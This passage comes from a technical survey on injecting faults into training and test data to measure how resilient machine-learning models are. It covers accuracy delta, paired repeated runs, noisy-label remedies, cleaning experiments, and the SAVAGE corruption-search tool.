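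Many benchmarks cover only one of these situations. Zhu and colleagues criticise earlier work on automated cleaning for assuming that errors follow the same distribution in training and test data. They also criticise *Jenga*, a Python library that adds missing values, outliers, typos and noisy measurements, for leaving the training data clean. Both set-ups answer legitimate questions, but neither shows how a model trained on biased records performs on clean ones.

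Damage to the test labels is different because it alters the measurement itself. Suppose each label in a two-class test set has probability *η* of being wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with true accuracy *a* then appears to have accuracy *a*(1 − *η*) + (1 − *a*)*η*, because a wrong answer counts as correct when the label is also wrong. With 20% of the test labels wrong, a model with 97% true accuracy scores 78.2% and one with 90% scores 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 7 points to 4.2.

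Budach and colleagues found that 20% more wrong test labels made them understate performance by up to about 10%, and they warn that this could lead a team to scrap a good model. Wrong labels in both the training and test sets can make performance look too high. Once the share of wrong labels in both sets passed one divided by the number of classes, measured performance began to rise again. With two classes, for example, a model trained on completely reversed labels can get every answer wrong and still score perfectly if the test labels are reversed too.

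The problem also affects models that predict numbers. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) built an artificial database of material properties in which they knew every error. With 15% of the records wrong, cleaning the training data reduced a model's average error from 0.175 to 0.136 on a logarithmic scale, an improvement of 22%. When they measured the same models against uncleaned test records, the errors appeared to be 0.319 and 0.269, an improvement of only 16%. These results also varied three to five times as much from one artificial database to the next, so a tester would have needed more repetitions to detect the improvement.

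### How dpEmu organises an experiment

The dpEmu library can handle most of these steps. The University of Helsinki (2019), where its developers worked, describes it as suitable for anything from a single model to a complicated software system. The tester first describes the data's structure as a tree. An Array node can represent a list, a matrix or one image. A Series node represents an ordered collection of items, and a TupleSeries node links collections whose items correspond, such as images and their labels. A tester can describe the same data with different trees, for example by treating a table as a single array or as a series of rows.

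Filters damage the data. The tester attaches them to the leaves of the tree, the nodes with nothing below them. Nurminen and colleagues supply dozens of filters, including blur, snow and sensor drift, and users can write their own.

dpEmu's *Tutorial I* demonstrates the process on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, stored as a row of 784 numbers between 0 and 255. The tree has a Series node at the root, for the collection, and one Array node below it, for the individual image. The first filter adds Gaussian noise, a random amount drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 20, or about 8% of the full range of brightness. The second filter replaces each pixel with "not a number", a marker for a missing value, with a probability of 0.3. On average, about 235 of the 784 pixels go missing.

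The background pixels in this example are stored as 0, so the noise makes about half of them negative unless the tester limits the result to the valid range. No camera or scanner would record negative values. Many learning algorithms also reject "not a number" values, so preprocessing has to fill the gaps first, and the experiment then tests the filling method as well as the model.

When creating a filter, the tester only names its parameters, such as "mean" and "std", and supplies the values later, so dpEmu's runner can try many values with the same tree. The runner takes the training and test data, a preprocessor, the tree, a list of fault-parameter sets and a list of models. Each model comes with one or more sets of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network. For every fault-parameter set, the runner starts a separate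 process that injects the faults, preprocesses the data and runs each model with each of its hyperparameter sets. The runner collects the scores in one table for plotting.

A setting for each model makes the runner train on clean data and use faulty data only for testing. A tester can list the same model twice, once with this setting and once without, to see whether training on faulty data makes it more tolerant of faults. According to dpEmu's documentation, the runner therefore preprocesses the faulty test data twice, once using the clean training data and once using the faulty training data. This matters for steps such as rescaling, which take their range from the training set.

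The runner has no matching setting for clean test data. Accuracy delta requires measuring the effect of training faults alone, so a tester can apply the tree directly to the training set and train the models outside the runner. The runner also has no setting for the number of repetitions, so the tester has to organise the repetitions.

The number of runs grows quickly. Five noise levels and four rates of missing pixels make 20 parameter sets. Testing three models with four hyperparameter settings each on every set would take 240 runs, and running each one 20 times would bring the total to 4,800. Nurminen and colleagues acknowledge that fault injection adds a third loop to the existing loops of training and hyperparameter search. Chan and colleagues needed 15.5 days to train the models for their 308 configurations.

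### Accuracy and accuracy delta

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Chan and colleagues considered it a poor measure of resilience because it mixes two properties: how well a model learns from good data, and how well it tolerates faults. They defined accuracy delta (AD) to isolate the second:

AD = (inputs the golden model gets right and the faulty model gets wrong) / (inputs the golden model gets right)

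Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs and the two models perform as follows.

| | Faulty model right | Faulty model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden model right | 8,800 | 900 | 9,700 |
| Golden model wrong | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Accuracy falls by 7 points, from 97% to 90%. Accuracy delta is 900/9,700, or 9.3%.

The fall in accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed. A faulty model that lost 700 correct answers and gained none would also score 90%, but its accuracy delta would be 7.2%. The difference matters if users rely on particular answers, or if the 900 losses include most of the stop signs. Accuracy delta doesn't count the 200 inputs that only the faulty model got right. A tester should report both numbers or print the table.

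Chan and colleagues also describe accuracy delta in words, as the relative change in the model's accuracy. This differs from the formula and gives 7/97, or 7.2%, in this example. They illustrate it with two models whose accuracies fall to 90%, the first from 93% and the second from 97%, and conclude that the first has the lower accuracy delta. Under the formula, this does not follow from the accuracies alone, because the formula counts only the correct answers that are lost. If the first model lost 900 of its 9,300 correct answers and gained 600 others, its accuracy delta would be 9.7%. If the second lost 700 of its 9,700 and gained none, its accuracy delta would be 7.2%.

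Accuracy delta can never be negative, and it is usually above zero even when there is no fault. Two models trained on the same clean data with different seeds might each get 9,700 inputs right, including 150 that the other gets wrong. The accuracy delta between them would be 1.5%. A tester should therefore train several golden models and use the accuracy delta between them as the background level, so that a harmless fault doesn't look damaging.

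Accuracy deltas are harder to compare between different types of model, because each delta leaves out the images that the golden model got wrong. On the road-sign data, the golden models of Chan and colleagues ranged in accuracy from 71.5% to 94.7%. The weakest model's delta therefore leaves out 28.5% of the images, which probably include many of the hardest. For groups of networks that vote together, Chan and colleagues counted only the test inputs that every golden model in the group classified correctly. Using a shared set like this for the individual models would make their scores easier to compare.

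### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Part of the difference between a golden model and a faulty one comes from chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the sources of this variation on five tasks involving images, text and proteins, changing one source at a time over 200 runs. How the examples were split into training and test sets caused the most variance. The network's random starting values generally caused less than half as much. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) likewise found that random splitting caused more variation than randomness in training.

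Much of the variation in measured accuracy comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 1,000 random inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, so a one-point drop between two separate test sets could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.3 points.

An injection experiment can use a new split and new seeds for each repetition, while keeping the split the same for the golden and faulty models within it. This design satisfies two recommendations that appear to conflict. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible, while *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* recommends using the same training and test subsets for all the algorithms being compared. Maurino (2026) used this design in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models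 with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, with 30 repetitions and one fixed split for all the fault rates in each.

Sharing the split allows a paired comparison, in which the tester analyses the difference within each repetition. The invented results below show the benefit.

| Repetition | Golden model's accuracy | Faulty model's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 97.4% | 96.9% | 0.5 |
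| 3 | 96.3% | 95.5% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.4 |
| Mean | 96.9% | 96.3% | 0.6 |

Some splits are easier than others, so both columns of accuracies vary by more than two points. If the tester treats them as unrelated samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.7 to 1.9 points, which leaves open whether the fault did any harm. The differences within each split vary much less, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8 points, so the drop is small but clear.

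Repetitions help less if they all share an arbitrary choice. A common mistake is to create one corrupted dataset and train 20 models on it with different seeds. All 20 results then depend on which records the injector happened to pick. Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for the variance of an average of *k* such runs, where *V* is the variance of a single run and *ρ* the average correlation between runs:

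variance of the average = *V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*

With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance of their average is about a third of *V*, the variance of a single run, so the 20 runs give about as precise an estimate as three independent ones. More runs cannot bring the variance below 0.3*V*. In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, varying only the starting values over up to 100 runs gave an estimate no better than one from two fully independent runs. Drawing new faults in every repetition fixes this problem.

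Ideally, each repetition would also include a new hyperparameter search, but this is slow. For 100 measurements, Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with a single search. Among the single-search methods, randomising everything else gave the best estimates, though how close they came to the ideal depended on the task.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose summarizing paired results by the share of repetitions in which one model beats the other. They call a result significant if the confidence interval for this share lies above 50%, and meaningful if the interval also extends above 75%. In simulations, this rule gave false alarms in about 5% of cases and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing single runs gave false alarms in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of real improvements. The share does not measure the size of the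 damage. In the table above, for example, the golden model wins all five times, but by an average of only 0.6 points.

Some statistical tests need a minimum number of repetitions to detect damage. Maurino and *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* both use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. With five pairs, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the damage. With six pairs, it can reach the threshold only if all the differences have the same sign.

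A large sweep can produce many false positives. Maurino tested 728 combinations of model, error type and corrupted column on data about online shoppers. Even if no fault had any effect, about 36 of them would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Maurino corrected for this and also required performance to change, in either direction, by an average of more than 5% of its value on clean data. 44 combinations passed both tests. Lowering the required change to 3% raised the number to 115, so a tester should choose the smallest change that matters before seeing the results.

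### Measures beyond accuracy

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If 90% of customers stay and 10% leave, a program that always predicts "stay" is 90% accurate but useless. Budach and colleagues therefore averaged the F1 scores of all the classes. Another option is AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so the tester doesn't have to choose a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

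For models that predict numbers, the choice of measure can make the same damage look large or small. Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023), in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, removed training records from chemistry datasets in steps of 10%. They found that the mean squared error (the average squared difference between predictions and true values) was more sensitive to the damage than R² (the share of variation that a model explains). On a fixed test set, though, the two measures carry the same information, because R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. If that variance is 4 and the error doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, R² falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

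An average over all test inputs can also hide harm to one group. Suppose a test set contains 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and the golden model is 90% accurate for both. After an injection, accuracy rises to 91% for the larger group and falls to 60% for the smaller. Overall accuracy drops by 2.1 points, to 87.9%, but the fairness gap between the groups grows from 0 to 31 points. Any experiment with structured faults should report results by group. In lending or hiring, it should also compare how often each group's qualified applicants are wrongly rejected.

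A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be positive, and likewise for other probabilities. Random label noise can damage calibration without changing any of the model's decisions. If a tester flips 20% of the training labels in a two-class problem, a case with a true probability *p* of being positive receives a positive label with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A model that fits these labels perfectly gives 77% when the true probability is 95%. The noise doesn't change the order of the cases or which side of 50% each one falls on, so AUC and accuracy stay the same. If the test labels contain the same noise, the model even appears perfectly calibrated.

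Manoj and colleagues point out that errors can make a model's uncertainty too wide by adding apparent scatter, but that a single wrong value copied into several records makes it too narrow by creating false agreement. A tester studying calibration should therefore inject both independent and repeated errors.

### Sweeping fault levels without misleading comparisons

Testing one fault rate shows little about where performance begins to fail, so the tester should try several, including zero, and space them most closely around the levels likely in practice. For each repetition, the tester can draw a new random number between 0 and 1 for every record and use those numbers at every fault rate, corrupting the records whose number is below the rate. The records corrupted at 10% are then also corrupted at 20%.

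Maurino summarises such a sweep by dividing the area between the performance curve and the clean baseline by the area under the baseline. Suppose a model's F1 score is 0.80 on clean data and 0.78, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.50 at fault rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The result is about −0.12, which means the model lost an average of 12% of its clean performance over the range. Most of that loss comes from fault rates above 40%, which may never occur in practice. Stopping the sweep at 40% would reduce the average loss to about 3%. The curve is more informative than the summary, particularly because damage does not always increase with the fault rate. In one of Maurino's experiments, a neural network's F1 score fell sharply up to a rate of 40% and had almost recovered by 80%.

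Testers need to choose hyperparameters the same way throughout the sweep. Maurino kept the software's default settings at every fault rate, so that only the data changed, but acknowledges that some models may have looked fragile because the defaults suited them badly. Rahal and colleagues avoided this by tuning their models before injecting any faults. If the real pipeline would be retuned on faulty data, the experiment can do the same, but it then measures the effects of worse training and worse choices of settings together. Testers who don't notice that their validation data, which is set aside for choosing settings, is corrupted will blame the learning algorithm for both effects.

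The final test set should not be used to make these choices. *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* holds back 20% of each dataset, splits the rest into training and validation sets to choose a cleaning method, and then uses the held-back data once. dpEmu can plot the best score among several hyperparameter settings at each fault level. If those scores come from the test data, picking the best one favors lucky results and makes the pipeline look more resilient than it is.

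Comparing different fault types is harder because their severities often have no common scale. Nurminen and colleagues could not say which of their image faults was the most harmful, since no amount of snow equals a given amount of blur. Putting every fault on a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve this. Budach and colleagues give a column a completeness of 0.8 if 20% of its values are missing, and a numeric column an accuracy of 0.8 if its values are off by an average of 20% of the column's mean. Matching scores do not make the two faults equally serious or equally likely. A fairer comparison uses the levels each fault reaches where the system will operate, such as the blur from a dirty lens and the snowfall on a typical winter day.

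## What random faults in training data do to models

At the same fault rate, randomly mislabelled records usually harm a model more than missing or repeated ones. Experiments on photographs, chest X-rays and loan applications support this, though road signs are a partial exception. The size of the harm varies much more than this ranking does. It depends on the number of classes, the amount of data and how easily the model memorises individual examples, so a finding that one model tolerates 30% wrong labels seldom applies to another dataset.

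### Twelve networks, three kinds of fault

The misread speed-limit sign comes from a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues tested twelve neural-network architectures with two to 50 layers. They trained seven of the networks on each of three datasets: the road signs, the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Their injector removed or mislabelled 10% to 80% of the training records, or repeated 10% to 50%, but did not change the test images. They also combined each group of seven into an ensemble, in which an answer needs more than half of the networks' votes to win.

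The table below gives the ensemble's accuracy at a fault rate of 30%, with that of the best single network in brackets.

| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8% (99.0%) | 90.3% (92.8%) | 92.4% (94.7%) |
| 30% repeated | 98.8% (99.0%) | 86.9% (84.6%) | 92.0% (93.2%) |
| 30% removed | 98.7% (97.1%) | 82.0% (79.4%) | 88.3% (86.4%) |
| 30% mislabelled | 97.6% (95.3%) | 79.9% (72.7%) | 91.6% (89.0%) |

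On clean data, the best single network outperformed the ensemble every time, but when data was mislabelled or missing, the ensemble did better on all three datasets, by as much as seven points on CIFAR-10.

Chan and colleagues also published accuracy deltas, the share of the golden model's correct answers that the faulty model gets wrong. These figures appear to be for the ensembles.

| Fault | CIFAR-10 at 10%, 30%, 50% | Road signs at 10%, 30%, 50% |
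|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 2.2%, 1.6%, 2.1% | 0.09%, 0.03%, 0.09% |
| Removal | 2.7%, 4.8%, 6.7% | 0.04%, 0.19%, 0.21% |
| Mislabelling | 3.3%, 17.2%, 38.6% | 0.13%, 0.60%, 8.23% |

Removing 30% of the road-sign records lowered the ensemble's accuracy by four points, more than mislabelling them did, yet its accuracy delta was only 0.19%. The figures in the two tables differ because an ensemble's delta counts only the images that every golden network classified correctly, which leaves out at least 28.5% of the road signs. Nearly all the accuracy lost to removal must have been on images that at least one golden network had already got wrong. On the images that the delta counts, mislabelling did more harm than removal here too.

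The faults affected single networks more. Pattabiraman, one of the study's co-authors, later said in a talk that 30% random mislabelling cut accuracy from 87% to 74% in the self-driving example. The 87% matches AlexNet's accuracy on the road signs. The drop to 74% implies an accuracy delta of at least 15%.

The study's best-known conclusion is that more accurate networks are not necessarily more resilient. Most of the support comes from CIFAR-10, where deep networks such as MobileNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 lost more of their correct answers to removal and mislabelling than the shallower ConvNet and DeconvNet. The road-sign results fit the conclusion less well. The three most accurate networks on clean data (VGG16, LeNet and a plain convolutional network) were also the three most resilient, and the least accurate was generally the least resilient. ResNet50 was the exception, ranking fourth in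 accuracy but proving less resilient than two networks that scored below it. Clean accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to resilience, but higher accuracy does not necessarily mean lower resilience.

### How a vote rescues the speed-limit sign

With 30% of the labels wrong, four of the seven networks still recognised the 70 km/h sign, and the ensemble got it right. At 50%, four of the seven each chose a different wrong sign, such as a right curve or a 20 km/h limit, so no answer had a majority. A plurality vote, in which the most popular answer wins even without a majority, would have classified this sign correctly by three votes to one. Over the whole test set, though, Chan and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two voting rules. They suggest that a car could alert the driver when its networks disagree like this.

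They measured disagreement with the Shannon equitability index, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a habitat is divided among species. If *pᵢ* is the share of votes for class *i* and *L* is the number of classes, the index is −Σ*pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *L*. A unanimous vote scores 0. The vote on the speed-limit sign at 50% mislabelling, in which three networks agreed and the other four each chose a different class, scores 0.39.

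Across the road signs at that fault rate, the index averaged 0.15 when the majority was right and 0.37 when it was wrong. A high value is a useful sign that the majority may be wrong, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. A carmaker would also need to know how often an alarm based on the index would go off for a correct answer, which cannot be worked out from these averages.

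### Why scattered errors cancel, and when they do not

Suppose a training set has 100 nearly identical images of a 70 km/h sign, and an injector has mislabelled 30 of them at random. The usual training method for classifiers adjusts the model for each example in proportion to the gap between the model's output and the label. If the model gives "70 km/h" a probability of 0.7, each of the 70 correct labels pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.3, and each of the 30 wrong labels pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. Both totals are 21, so the probability settles at 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is spread over 42 other signs, averaging less than 0.01 each, so the model still predicts "70 km/h" by a wide margin.

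Under uniform noise with *K* classes and a fault rate *η*, the true class remains the most common label as long as 1 − *η* > *η*/(*K* − 1), or equivalently *η* < (*K* − 1)/*K*. The limit is about 98% for 43 classes of road sign, 90% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 50% for a yes-or-no question. This helps explain why the road-sign ensemble performed so well despite the faults. Errors concentrated in one group of records do not cancel in this way, because similar records are wrong in the same way.

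The limit assumes plenty of data. With two classes and 30% of labels wrong, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones about 16% of the time in a group of five similar records, but less than 0.01% of the time in a group of 101.

It also assumes that the model treats the 100 images alike. A large network can tell them apart by their backgrounds or by a scratch on the sign, and can learn a separate answer for each. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which deep networks fitted randomly assigned labels with no training errors. A network that memorises wrong labels no longer averages them out, and it may repeat the mistake on new images that resemble the mislabelled ones. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor resilience of the deeper networks on CIFAR-10 to this kind of overfitting, although they did not measure memorisation directly. *Pervasive Label Errors in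 Test Sets* (2021) similarly reports that on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the 18-layer ResNet beat the 50-layer one on the corrected labels when enough of the test images had originally been mislabelled.

Removing training records at random leaves a model with fewer examples to learn from but doesn't introduce false ones. The loss matters most where there were few examples to begin with. Suppose a model has to estimate how often a feature appears in a class, and the true figure is 10%. Halving a class of 1,000 records raises the standard error of the estimate from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points, while halving a class of 20 raises it from 6.7 to 9.5 points. Small groups can also disappear. If a dataset has only three night-time images of some sign, removing half the records at random deletes all three about one time in eight.

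A class can be fragile without being rare. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, but when Chan and colleagues removed 30% of the images, cats were affected most, and the ensemble usually mistook them for dogs or frogs. Dogs were resilient, although the networks had often misclassified them even after training on clean data. Testers should therefore measure resilience separately for each class.

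### Five remedies compared

Developers who cannot find the wrong labels can still change how they train the model. *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 200 papers and chose five such remedies to compare. Its opening example used children's chest X-rays that two doctors had checked image by image. A ResNet50 trained to detect pneumonia was 90% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 55% when 10% of the training labels were wrong. It therefore misclassified at least 39% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The remedies reduced this loss by very different amounts.

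| Remedy | How it works | Accuracy delta |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Gives the recorded class slightly less than full probability | 5% |
| Ensemble | Lets five different networks vote | 5% |
| Knowledge distillation | Trains a network partly on the outputs of an earlier copy of itself | 13% |
| Robust loss | Changes the training penalty so that wrong labels have less influence | 15% |
| Label correction | Trains a second network on clean examples to correct the labels | 29% |

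With two classes, 10% random noise is far below the limit derived above, so something else must have caused the collapse to 55%. Memorisation is a plausible cause, since a 50-layer network had only 5,239 images to learn from. The example is therefore not a good guide to two-class problems in general.

The full comparison covered seven networks, three datasets and fault rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, with 20 evaluations of each configuration. Ensembles were the most resilient in most configurations, followed by label smoothing. On the road-sign dataset, removing records harmed every network less than mislabelling them, even when half the records were removed. Combining mislabelling with either of the other faults did about as much harm as mislabelling alone.

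With *K* classes and a smoothing amount *α*, label smoothing gives the recorded class a target probability of 1 − *α* + *α*/*K* and every other class *α*/*K*. For three classes and *α* = 0.1, the targets are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. Chan and colleagues used a variant in which the model determines how to divide the small remainder. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020) found smoothing competitive with methods designed to correct for noise, and showed that it is mathematically related to them. This is surprising because, as the paper points out, smoothing is equivalent to injecting uniform noise into the labels. An intuitive reason it helps is that softening a wrong label moves it closer to the right one, so the model gains less from fitting the mistake exactly.

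The other remedies depended heavily on the setting:

- Knowledge distillation gave ResNet50 its best clean accuracy on the road signs, 97%, but an accuracy delta of 42% at 30% mislabelling. At high fault rates, the student network copied its teacher's mistakes.
- Robust loss helped some deep networks but did worse than no remedy at all on the shallow ConvNet. On the small X-ray dataset, it reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 90% to 74% before anyone had injected a fault.
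- Label correction had the lowest accuracy delta of all on the X-rays and CIFAR-10 at 50% mislabelling, but the second highest on the road signs, where the correcting network had 43 classes to handle.

When half the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random, the labels contain no information about the truth. Label correction could still learn in the X-ray experiment because the experimenters had kept part of the training data clean for it, which they did not do for the other remedies.

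Ensembles also have drawbacks that the accuracy deltas do not show. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the five-network ensemble was 85% accurate, while ResNet50 alone reached 93%. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much computation for each prediction. Label smoothing adds almost no computation, so it is the natural first choice when computing time is limited.

Later work supports the main ranking. In *Building resilient ML applications using ensembles against faulty training data* (2026), Chan again found that ensembles were the most resilient technique against wrong labels, and extended the result to object detection, in which a model must locate objects as well as name them. Ensembles did best when their members had different architectures. The thesis also introduces D-semble, a program that searches for a resilient combination of networks within a time limit. All this work comes from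 the same laboratory, so confirmation from elsewhere would carry more weight.

### Tables of chemical and financial data

Most models of tabular data are much smaller than image networks, and some tables contain far more records than the model needs. Rahal and colleagues tested how many records can be missing before it affects the models' predictions. Their models predicted how long short DNA-like molecules take to pass through a chromatography column, which separates mixtures. Each experiment uses laboratory time and materials, so it is useful to know how few are enough.

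In one study, researchers cut the training portions of two datasets, each with about 870 molecules, in steps until 10% remained, or roughly 70 records. On the first dataset, gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, explained 80% to 82% of the variation in the test data throughout. Support vector regression, which fits a smooth function and ignores small errors, held steady until 60% of the training records were removed, then fell to 74%. On the second, noisier dataset, both models' performance began to decline after about 70% of the training records were removed.

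Rahal and colleagues conclude that 30% of the data was enough for the best performance. They tested on about 175 records and reported no repetitions, so differences of one or two points are too small to show which size is best. However, the evidence that performance stayed flat over a wide range of sizes is convincing.

They also tried removing records only of molecules that had lost sulphur atoms, and the explained variation on the first dataset rose as high as 98%. They seem to have removed these records before splitting the data, which would have changed the test set as well. The explained variation may therefore have risen only because the remaining molecules were easier to predict.

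Budach and colleagues ran a much broader study, testing fifteen algorithms for classification, predicting numbers and clustering (sorting unlabelled records into groups). They varied six aspects of data quality: consistent representation, completeness, accuracy of the inputs, accuracy of the target, uniqueness and class balance. As with the chemistry data, missing values in the training set alone usually did little harm to classifiers.

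Maurino's credit-risk experiments gave more surprising results. The prepared data cover 28,637 loans, and about 22% of the borrowers in the original file had defaulted. Maurino trained each classifier on 80% of the records and measured its F1 score for defaults on clean test data. The table shows five of the nine classifiers with published results. Its last column gives the average over runs in which a single data column had gaps.

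| Classifier | Clean | 30% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels | 30% duplicates | 30% missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

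Wrong labels lowered the scores of all nine models. The results at 50% match what theory predicts for two classes, because when half the labels are wrong, they contain no information about who defaulted. Guessing by coin toss would identify half the defaulters, and 22% of the borrowers flagged would be actual defaulters, giving an F1 score of 0.30. The neural network and naive Bayes scored almost exactly that.

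The apparent benefits of bad data are harder to believe. Duplicates raised the scores of eight classifiers, and missing values raised those of seven. Maurino suggests that mild damage may discourage overfitting, but that cannot easily explain the gains of linear discriminant analysis, which draws its boundary from the average and spread of each class. Repeating a random 30% of some 23,000 training rows barely changes either quantity, so it should not have much effect on the score, yet the score rose from 0.83 to 0.96. The same classifier also improved with outliers, noise and missing values. An unnoticed difference between the clean run and all the damaged ones, perhaps in preprocessing, would better explain these gains.

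The neural network's drop to zero when one column had missing values also looks more like a failure to handle blanks than an effect of lost information. Maurino reports no repeated runs for this experiment. The later study of online shoppers, with 30 repetitions, found a meaningful change in only 44 of 728 combinations of model, error and column.

### When cleaning helps and when it harms

Goswami and colleagues tested whether deleting mislabeled records improves models, using 16 public datasets of images, text, tables and time series. They injected four kinds of label noise at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, and compared models trained on the noisy data with models trained after one of four automatic methods had deleted suspicious records.

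The harm from uniform noise varied widely across datasets. Without cleaning, the F1 score averaged over the three rates fell from 84.0 to 82.1 out of 100 on the Adult income data, from 74.3 to 63.2 on CIFAR-10, and from 68.2 to 48.7 on recordings of whale calls. It rose by half a point on a set of heart-rhythm recordings. Goswami and colleagues explain such gains by saying noise can prevent overfitting, though half a point could also be chance.

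Three of the four cleaning methods made no significant difference to the final models overall. Goswami and colleagues take this as evidence that deep networks are naturally robust to label noise. But the 11-point drop on CIFAR-10 suggests that, at least for that dataset, the noise did real harm and cleaning failed to undo it. The best method there recovered less than two points.

Cleaning could also make the model much worse. The fourth method, confident learning, deletes records whose labels a trained model assigns a low probability. On CIFAR-10 with no injected noise, it cut the score from 74.3 to 46.0. Such a method can discard correct but unusual examples, which are especially useful for training. SimiFeat, which compares each label with those of similar records, was the best at finding injected errors. It also raised the score on film reviews from 84.9 to 90.3 when no errors had been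 injected.

Goswami and colleagues tuned the methods only lightly, because someone with dirty data does not know where the errors are and so has little to tune against. Confident learning might do better with more careful tuning. A developer should train one model with cleaning and one without, and compare them on test labels that people have checked.

### Signs of bad data inside the network

Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, looked for traces of bad data inside the network during training, whereas all the experiments above judge a model by its answers. They recorded the weights, which set how strongly one unit influences the next; the biases, which are constants added to each unit's total; and the gradients, which determine how much each training step changes the weights and biases. Their models performed three software-engineering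 tasks: finding security flaws in code, spotting duplicate bug reports and predicting which code changes would introduce defects.

For the security task, 83% of the models trained on data with label noise had unusually small weights, averaging about 0.01 in some layers compared with 0.23 in models trained on clean data. Biases were close to zero in 77% of them, and gradients were unstable in 68%. LineVul, one of the two models, was 94% accurate when trained on clean data and 77% accurate in runs where small weights were the only symptom. Models trained on clean data attended strongly to data types and network addresses connected with known flaws, while those trained on noisy data attended more to line breaks and routine keywords.

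The pulls described earlier help explain the unstable gradients. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.95, a correct label pulls on the model with a strength of 0.05, while a wrong label pulls with a strength of 0.95, or 19 times as hard. A few wrong labels can therefore dominate the later stages of training.

The symptoms varied with the task and the fault. Label noise produced abnormal weights in most models of code but in only 10% to 17% of those for bug reports. In defect prediction, the main problem was class imbalance, which left 87% of the models with vanishing gradients. The signal reaching their first layers was a million times weaker than at the output, compared with a hundred times weaker in clean training. Shah and colleagues found similar percentages in six further datasets. After cleaning, near-zero biases in the models of code fell from 82% to 5%.

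For most of these faults, Shah and colleagues compared existing noisy datasets with cleaned versions from earlier research instead of injecting the faults themselves. The noisy versions often had several problems at once, such as wrong labels and outdated examples. The symptoms are therefore a sign that something is probably wrong with the data, but they are weaker evidence of which fault caused them. Injecting one fault at a time into the cleaned versions would separate the causes.

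## How to search for the most damaging plausible corruption

Random injection tends to understate the risk from bad data because it spreads errors almost evenly. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training records come from one district. If an injector corrupts 10% of all records at random, it will probably hit no more than 125 of the district's records in any of 100 attempts. An office there that enters the wrong code every time would corrupt all 1,000 with the same total number of errors, a pattern that random injection would almost never produce.

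Testers can write such patterns by hand, but then they test only the weaknesses they have already thought of. SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors) instead searches for the error patterns that most lower a performance measure the tester chooses, within limits the tester sets on the damage. Zhu and colleagues, who built it, found no such search in earlier benchmarks of dirty data, including CleanML and REIN.

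### How SAVAGE describes a corruption

SAVAGE represents the causes of errors in a dependency graph. Each column of the clean table has a node, and so does its corrupted version. An arrow from a clean column to a corrupted one means that the clean column affects whether or how the other is corrupted. Other nodes, called noise variables, add randomness. The graph leaves out relations between clean columns, such as the effect of education on income.

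The graph can represent selection bias with an optional node that determines whether a record enters the dataset. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a computer error in a gynaecological ward drops some female patients from a medical dataset. Arrows run from the patient's sex and a noise variable to the selection node.

The graph shows which columns matter, and a corruption template defines how to corrupt the records. Part of the template is a selection pattern, a set of conditions that a record must meet before it can be corrupted. Each condition is a single value or a range, such as an age between 25 and 40. The rest of the template determines what happens to the matching records. The search sets the limits of the ranges and the probability of an error.

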